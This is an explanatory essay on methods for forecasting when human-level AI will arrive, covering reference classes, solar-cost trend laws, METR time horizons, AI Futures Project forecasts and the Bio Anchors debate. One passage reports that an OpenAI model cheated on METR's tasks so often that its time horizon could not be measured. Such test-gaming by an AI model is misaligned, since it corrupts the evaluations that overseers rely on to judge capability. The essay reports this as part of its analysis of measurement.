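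Yudkowsky is right that the evidence from railways and essays does not show that a crude comparison helps with something nobody has built. Hanson is extrapolating when he says confidently that it does. But Yudkowsky's alternative is little help to someone who has to plan for AI. He proposed reasoning about causes and making only weak, vague predictions, and in 2005 he thought nobody could put a number on the date of AI at all.

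The choice of class also matters less than the tennis comparison suggests, as long as forecasters agree on what AI is. The point estimates in Davidson's table for the probability of AGI by 2036 range from 4% to 12%, so anyone using them in 2021 would have thought it unlikely. Forecasts differ much more when one person compares AI with other technologies and another compares it with the origin of life. These two people disagree about what human-level AI would be, and counting past cases cannot settle that.

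### Is any class good enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) went further than Yudkowsky in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which concerns the risk that AI causes human extinction. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or showing a good record on other questions. For asteroids, the physics of impacts and the record of thousands of small strikes allow a reasonable estimate of the risk from a large one. For extinction caused by AI, they found no suitable reference class and no adequate theory.

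They thought that a forecaster's track record could not fill the gap either. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1%. To be 95% sure from their scores which one is better, someone would have to check around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, or a trillion with the Brier score. So track records cannot show whether a person who puts the risk of extinction at 1% should have said one in a million.

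Much of this does not carry over to forecasting the date of human-level AI. The scoring problem concerns tiny probabilities, while the competing estimates for AGI by 2036 are more like 5% and 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor also exempt forecasts of AI milestones, which they consider more achievable and meaningful because these events are neither unique nor rare. They object instead that definitions of AGI are either too vague to check or too easy to meet to be meaningful. For example, they accepted a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match people by 2040, because the question covered only exam performance.

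They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on a probability that nobody can justify, though they do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, disagreed, arguing that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy too. Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts.

The first commercial fusion power station, like human-level AI, lacks a suitable reference class. One obvious comparison is nuclear fission, which physicists discovered at the end of 1938 and which was supplying electricity to a grid by 1954. A forecaster who relied on that case in 1955 would have expected fusion power within a couple of decades, as Bhabha did. Another possible class is past predictions of fusion power, but every one whose date has passed was wrong. A forecaster could use Flyvbjerg's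 construction projects to estimate how late a planned station might be, but not when physicists will know how to build one.

Davidson's class of ambitious research goals fits fusion as well as it fits AI. Serious work on both began in the 1950s, so with *N* = 300 the formula gives fusion a little under a 3% chance of success by 2036, almost the same as AI. Fusion forecasters also have to choose between classes that give very different answers, and they have no better rule for choosing than AI forecasters do.

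Fusion forecasters have more to go on than AI forecasters once they have chosen a reference class. Davidson considers his method less useful when forecasters can measure what fraction of the work is complete, or when an event has clear precursors. Forecasters can rule out a large settlement on Mars in the next few years without a prior, because it would require launches and landings that people would see long in advance. Fusion researchers can estimate how far they are from a power station, so they can also give the reference class less weight. AI forecasters have no such estimate, so they depend more heavily on a reference class that fits no better than the one for fusion. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the lack of a reference class for AI risk as "a matter of degree, not kind", and the comparison with fusion supports the same conclusion about forecasting the date of human-level AI.

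## Trend extrapolation

Forecasters of solar power rarely need a reference class because they have decades of data on the prices they want to predict. Solar panels cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars, an average fall of about 12% a year. AI forecasters also have a steep and fairly regular trend in METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can complete. But a time horizon doesn't directly measure how close AI is to human level, so extrapolating the trend isn't enough to forecast when AI will get there.

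### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law states that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time. If *C*₀ is the cost today and *μ* is the rate of decline, the cost after *t* years is:

*C* = *C*₀ × e^(−*μt*)

With *μ* = 0.10, the cost halves about every seven years. Wright's law uses production instead of time. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. If *x* is cumulative production as a multiple of today's, then:

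*C* = *C*₀ × *x*^(−*w*)

Each doubling of cumulative solar production has cut the price of panels by about 20%, which makes *w* about 0.32. If production stopped, costs would stop falling under Wright's law but keep falling under Moore's law. In practice it is hard to tell which law is right, because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative solar production doubles every 2.2 years and each doubling cuts the price by 20%, the price falls by about 10% a year, a constant rate that also fits Moore's law.

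In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies. They made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data up to each date, and compared them with later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind.

Farmer and Lafond (2016) worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it falls by the average amount plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error is:

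*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Here *s* is the typical size of the yearly shock, *t* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The *t* term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The *t*²/*m* term comes from not knowing the true slope, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

Rounded values for solar panels are a 10% yearly decline, *s* = 0.15 and *m* = 33. Ten years ahead, the central forecast is 37% of today's price, and the error formula gives about a two-thirds chance of a price between 21% and 63%. Twenty years ahead, the central forecast is 14% and the range is 6% to 32%. (Farmer and Lafond's fuller version lets one year's shock carry over into the next, which widens these ranges.)

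The dates are less precise than they might seem from the prices. The forecaster expects the price to halve in seven years, but the typical error by then is as large as four years of the expected decline. She should therefore allow about four years either way, even though solar power is one of the most predictable technologies.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and that the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026),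 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *h*

In this formula, *p* is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person *h* hours. A more capable AI has a higher *α*, and *β* measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so *h* = 2^(*α*/*β*). At the 80% horizon the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, which makes *h* smaller by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*). If *β* is 0.6, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

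A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success can be much higher or lower on a particular task. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

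Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line did. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

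| Models released | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top row of the new version relies on their old scores. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Progress evidently sped up, but some of the difference between the columns comes from the change in tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Solar forecasters do not have this problem, because a price in dollars does not depend on a choice of tasks.

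### Running out of hard tasks

The best models soon reached the top of METR's scale. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Continuing the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this in case the recent speed-up was real. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours within weeks. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the suite and METR had few harder ones to distinguish it from a better model.

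Benchmark saturation is worst for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. In May 2026 it added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

AI companies also have strong reasons to do well on this kind of task. They train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. This is easiest when a computer can score the attempts, as it does for METR's tasks. Models may therefore improve faster on the test than on work that can't be scored automatically, even if the developer never trains on the test itself.

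A model can also score well on a test by cheating instead of doing the task. METR checks for this, but in June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not settle on a time horizon for it. Metavert reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Subsidies can also distort solar prices by pushing a panel's price below what it cost to make, but the buyer still gets a working panel.

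METR responded by building longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

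### From three hours to a working year

To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point, a doubling time and a threshold. One starting point is the Mythos preview's 80% horizon, which was about three hours in May 2026. If the threshold is a working year of about 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 667-fold, which takes 9.4 doublings (log₂ 667). If it is a working month of 167 hours, reaching it takes 5.8 doublings.

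| Threshold | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | 1.9 years (spring 2028) | 3.4 years (autumn 2029) |
| One working year | 9.4 | 3.1 years (mid-2029) | 5.5 years (autumn 2031) |

The threshold affects the forecast date about as much as the slope does. Someone who requires only a working month but expects slow progress forecasts nearly the same date as someone who requires a full year and expects fast progress. The required success rate also affects the date. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.3 doublings, or nine months on the faster trend.

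Errors in the horizon itself matter much less. In November 2026 a LessWrong user, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for METR's uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were shakier, and a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. That sounds serious, but a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at four months each it would shift the date by about five months. (The check could not rule out one bias that would affect the slope: METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.)

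Measurement errors matter less in forecasting AI than in forecasting solar prices. When a quantity doubles every few months, even a large error in measuring it shifts the forecast date only slightly, whereas an error of the same proportion in a solar price falling 10% a year would shift the date by over eight years. If human-level AI meant only a 2,000-hour horizon at 80% success, its date might be easier to forecast than the date of a given solar price.

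### What an hour of task length is worth

Extrapolating the horizon assumes that the next doublings will be about as hard as the earlier ones. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs on METR's tasks to test how a task's difficulty for AIs varies with the time it takes humans. They estimated the shape of the curve from the data rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Half-hour tasks were little harder for AIs than two-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

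A chart of chip performance or atmospheric carbon dioxide shows a physical quantity, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon is an estimate that depends on the statistical model used to produce it. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that AI capability has no good scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark, or one more doubling of the horizon, may not always be the same increase in ability. He concludes that nobody can properly say whether AI progress is exponential or stalling.

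This goes too far when the aim is to forecast a date. A forecaster only needs the trend to stay steady until it reaches the threshold, which it can do even if the steps are unequal in some deeper sense. Lewis's argument still weakens the reason for expecting the trend to stay steady, particularly beyond 16 hours, where METR had too few tasks to see how difficulty changes.

### The gap between the test and the job

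The greater difficulty is choosing the threshold. A solar forecaster extrapolates the quantity she wants to predict. If a utility will buy panels at 20 cents a watt, she extends the price trend to 20 cents and reads off the year. An AI forecaster can extend the trend in horizon to any length and still not know whether an AI with that horizon could do people's jobs.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR warns against this reading. The people it times have never seen the project before, so they are closer to new hires than to experienced staff, and a task that takes them two hours might take much less time for someone who knows the code. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. METR expects time horizons to differ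 by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Recent data from inside AI companies gives some idea of the size of the gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI in research with METR-style horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, extrapolation gave 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, the internal figures were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

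A fixed gap between the test and real work would not matter much. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind, or 20 months on the fast trend. A widening gap matters more because it means that real work is on a slower trend. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did, though four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate. Critics also told him that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which could badly distort the result. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, even a perfect AI would have no 80% horizon.

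Other tests of real work gave similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In each case, someone had to judge the quality of the work, as in most office jobs.

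### How the AI Futures Model crosses the gap

The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit attempt to derive a date from the trend. Each forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the group's model converts it into a requirement for effective compute. In April, Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years of work to one. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about half a year at his doubling time of four months.

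Lifland and colleagues came to see "huge weaknesses" in this method. Choosing a horizon is difficult, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. Even slightly superexponential growth changes the forecast a lot. If, using calendar time for simplicity, the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon goes from three hours to a working year in 2.1 years, compared with 3.1 years if every doubling takes four months. After 40 months the horizon becomes infinite, because the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 40 months. An infinite horizon would mean only that the AI's chance of success no longer fell below the required rate on longer tasks. A few years of data cannot confirm or rule out such a curve.

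In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement, based on coding uplift (the speed-up AI gives to engineers) and AI companies' revenue. The group prefers uplift because its members are less unsure what level corresponds to an Automated Coder. For the simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, giving a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

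Uplift is closer to the target than the time horizon is, but it is harder to measure. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are kept, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is spring 2030 with a starting value of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with a starting value of 4, so the choice of evidence about present uplift moves the date by two and a half years. The Anthropic staff's estimates had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought progress was slower.

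Revenue is much easier to measure. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But revenue also depends on competition and prices, and no level of it would show that a company could do without its engineers.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. It is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. The group's forecasts for the Automated Coder changed as follows during 2026:

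| Forecaster | Median in January | Median in April | Median in August | 10% and 90% dates in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 and April 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 and October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 and January 2050 |

These dates assume that companies move as fast as is technically feasible. The early ends of the ranges are within months of one another, but the late ends are forty years apart. The three forecasters use the same model, so their disagreement must come mostly from the inputs each chooses and how much each trusts the result.

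### The November surprise

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. On 5 November, after unusually close access to Anthropic, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

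They responded partly with new extrapolations. They extended the recent growth in the speedup that Anthropic's staff report in their own work, and got mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027. They also reran their old model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

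Filtering the model in this way is a reasonable use of new evidence, but it relies on futures that the authors thought very unlikely and so had little reason to examine closely. They have not determined why the model was wrong. The evidence behind the revision is also hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

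### Whether scaling is slowing

Exponential trends in technology eventually slow, and some researchers have expected AI's to do so soon. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pre-training, in which models learn from text, would end in its existing form because there is only one internet to supply the text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, but that may also run into limits. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an analysis of version 1.1 of METR's time horizons, predicted that growth in the horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can easily increase a small part of its budget tenfold, but once that part is most of the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole.

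The 2026 data shows no such slowdown so far on tasks that a computer can mark. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for November, about half the original seven. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's Anthropic assessment, in which METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. The evidence is more limited for work that requires judgement, and Naam's figures suggest slower growth there.

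We still can't tell from this when a slowdown will come. A curve that will eventually level off looks almost like an exponential in its early stages. METR does not fit such a curve to its data because small differences in the early points would produce very different ceilings. Solar forecasters cannot see a ceiling in advance either, but they have a much longer record. If time horizons behaved like Farmer and Lafond's costs, extending a three-year-old trend by three years would give twice the error variance that future shocks alone would produce, because *t*²/*m* would equal *t*. With 33 years of solar prices, the error variance of a three-year forecast is only 9% higher than future shocks alone would produce.

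## Using the human brain as a benchmark

The amount of compute used to train AI has grown steadily for years. As with the time horizon, extending that trend gives a date only if forecasters know what level would be enough, and there is no theory of intelligence from which to calculate it. They can instead use the human brain as a working example, since it does human-level cognitive work on about 20 watts. If they can estimate how much calculation the brain performs, they can ask when computers will do as much.

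### Moravec's comparison

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky (2021) retells his reasoning in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written mostly as an invented dialogue. Moravec estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second by scaling up from the retina, whose calculations scientists understood better than those of any other part of the brain. He then extended the trend in computer speeds and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but nobody knew how to make one think.

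In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's figure. Estimates vary this much because it isn't obvious what to count. A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons), each doing the equivalent of ten calculations a second, would perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second. The true figure could be lower if many of those signals are redundant, or higher if slow chemical changes inside neurons also process information.

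If computers double in speed every year, even a thousandfold error of this kind moves the forecast date by only about ten years, because it amounts to ten doublings. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec defend himself with this argument.

A worse problem with the comparison is that Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a mind but left out what it would take to produce one. A newborn's brain needs about twenty years of learning before it can do most jobs.

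### Cotra's model in steps

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to include that cost in a 2020 draft report usually called *Bio Anchors*. She was forecasting "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, describes in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. In practice, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a neural network to do the hardest tasks that people do.

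She started from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neural networks may be less efficient than brains, so she assumed the AI would need about ten times as much computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

The second step uses this to estimate the compute needed for training. Nobody knew how much learning such a network would need, so Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is a human lifetime. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. At the other extreme, the evolution anchor assumes that developers would have to repeat the work of natural selection, performing about as many calculations as the brains of all the animals that have ever lived.

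The anchors that most influenced the result fall between these and assume a brain-sized network trained in the usual way. Such a network learns by attempting a task repeatedly, about 10¹³ times in Yudkowsky's paraphrase of the model, so the compute required depends on how long each attempt lasts. The table combines that number with 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to show roughly how the requirement grows with the length of an attempt.

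| Anchor | Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-second attempts | 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 1 | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-hour attempts | 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 3,600 | 4 × 10³² FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, one-year attempts | 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ × 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Evolution | All animal brains in history | About 10⁴¹ FLOP |

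Cotra called the length of an attempt the "horizon", which differs from METR's time horizon. A model might learn from very short attempts and still be able to do long tasks. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that practises writing the next sentence of an essay and can then write a whole essay by repeating the step. The report's technical reviewers said its most contentious question was whether the hardest human tasks can be broken up like this.

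In the third step, Cotra projected what developers could afford. Karnofsky put the cost of training a brain-sized network on long tasks at around a million trillion dollars in 2021, and Cotra thought spending on one model might eventually reach a trillion. The cost would therefore have to fall by a factor of a million, or about twenty halvings. If better chips and better algorithms each halved the cost every two and a half years, together they would halve it every 15 months, and twenty halvings would take 25 years.

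In the last step, Cotra combined the anchors by giving each a weight and spreading its estimate over several orders of magnitude. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the total weight that falls on requirements a developer could afford by that year. Epoch AI explains in its summary that she reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low, so the probability cannot exceed 90%.

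Her median was about 2050, though summaries differ by a few years. Karnofsky reports a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### More than a lifetime of compute

Developers passed the lifetime anchor long ago. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the anchor, in February 2025. The largest estimate in Epoch's data is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. That equals the computation of about 940 human lifetimes, or 94 with Cotra's tenfold allowance for inefficiency.

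These figures are rough, since companies rarely publish them. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch's least certain estimates could be 31 times too high or too low. But even if the estimate for Astra is 31 times too high, its training used about as much computation as a human brain does in thirty lifetimes.

So a lifetime's worth of calculation is not enough to produce human-level AI with the methods developers have used so far. It could still be enough with better methods, because people learn what they know with that much. However, people also start with a brain shaped by evolution, which the lifetime anchor leaves out. Someone who agrees with Chen and colleagues that human-level AI has already arrived could reasonably say that the anchor was at most a thousand times too low, which is a fairly small error for such a crude comparison.

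The size of a training run is also a poor guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some of the most capable models available. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

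### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks brain comparisons are almost useless for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power but knew almost nothing about the other two factors. A mind requires less computing power as knowledge grows, and biology provides only one data point, the amount evolution needed using methods unlike any engineer's.

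He is confident that a machine could eventually do what a brain does with less computing power. A neuron can usually fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can simulate a thousand simultaneous steps by doing them one after another, but a thousand slow processors cannot always replace a fast one, because some steps need the result of the previous step.

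Yudkowsky criticizes using the brain's computation as a benchmark by applying the same reasoning to energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they also use calculations in completely different ways, and that the comparison seems plausible only because nobody understands the details.

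Yudkowsky also doubted that Cotra could treat better algorithms as a steady reduction in the compute needed for a given result. Her model had that amount halving every two to three years. At that rate it would have fallen roughly fiftyfold over the fifteen years to 2021, so researchers should have been able to match the AI of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and fifty times the compute. Yudkowsky found this absurd, since those methods could not train networks of more than a few layers.

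### What the defenders replied

Karnofsky's main reply, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that Cotra did not need to predict how developers would build the AI. Her model estimates when they could afford one expensive method. If that method would work, someone will probably have succeeded by then, either with it or with something cheaper. The date is therefore a soft upper bound, and a discovery of the kind Yudkowsky expects would only make the AI arrive sooner. Even the evolution anchor, which almost everyone considers much too high, implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

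This works only if the expensive method would succeed, and Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. He expected a brain-sized version of GPT-3, trained with the techniques of the time, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Models have since far surpassed that level. Developers also added new techniques, above all reinforcement learning, so this progress does not quite prove that size alone would have been enough. But it makes Karnofsky's assumption look much safer than it did in 2021.

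Karnofsky responded to the point about 20 watts by saying he would take energy seriously as a benchmark if AI improved steadily as it used more energy, and if AI with an insect's power supply had roughly an insect's abilities. He thought computation came close to meeting this standard. Cotra estimated that large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, and an Open Philanthropy intern who compared the models with bees concluded that AI could probably match the bee's most impressive abilities.

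The match between computation and ability is harder to see with larger brains. GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's brain on the same scale, yet it could write an essay and could not find food or escape a predator as a mouse can. Computation may predict ability in general, but it is much less useful for predicting which abilities an AI will have, and forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on the abilities that AI gains last.

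Other defenders pointed out that AI research is not independent of evolution, since researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain, including neural networks. This gives some reason to expect AI and the brain to need similar amounts of computation, but doesn't show how similar the amounts would be.

### Why the date was wrong

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) describes the later revisions. In 2023 Davidson published a version that allowed AI to speed up its own development, with a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch's newer data, and the same model gave a median of 2030.

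Alexander traces most of the error to how fast effective compute grew. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch's figures it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, when Cotra had expected them to improve by about 30%.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on the image-recognition test Davidson also used, where the compute required had halved every 16 months. She slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Alexander cites later research showing that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had acknowledged the weakness, writing "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

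The growth rate affects the forecast date much more than the estimate of the brain does. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3, which used roughly 10²³ FLOP, to human-level AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, covering it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. Changing the estimate of the brain by a factor of ten moves the date by less than two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster.

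The faster rate also means developers are further up the table than the raw figures indicate. If algorithms have tripled in efficiency every year since 2020, Astra's training run was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP using 2020 methods, which is already above the rough figure for a brain-sized network learning from one-second attempts.

Alexander concludes that the model was basically sound, since correcting one or two inputs gives a date that fits current opinion. This is a weak test, because current opinion is another set of forecasts, many by people who rely on the same trends in compute, and the twelve orders of magnitude remain a guess. Cotra's range was also too narrow, since she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had warned in 2022 that she treated important inputs, including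 algorithmic progress, as single values instead of ranges.

Yudkowsky was right that progress in knowledge would make the forecast date wrong, and to expect AI sooner than 2050. But Alexander sees no sign so far of the kind of break with existing methods that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. Researchers could measure the progress as it happened, and a forecaster who had measured it better in 2020 would have got a much earlier date from the same model.

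### Birds and the Sun

Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, just as human brains show that human-level intelligence is, but this was little help in predicting when people would build a machine that could fly. Yudkowsky notes that in 1901, two years before the first aeroplane flew, people were still saying that it would take another fifty years.

A forecaster who took the weight of the heaviest flying birds as the limit for flying machines would have wrongly concluded that no machine could carry a person. The heaviest living birds that can fly weigh around 20 kilograms. Large birds struggle to stay up because doubling a bird's length, width and height gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight.

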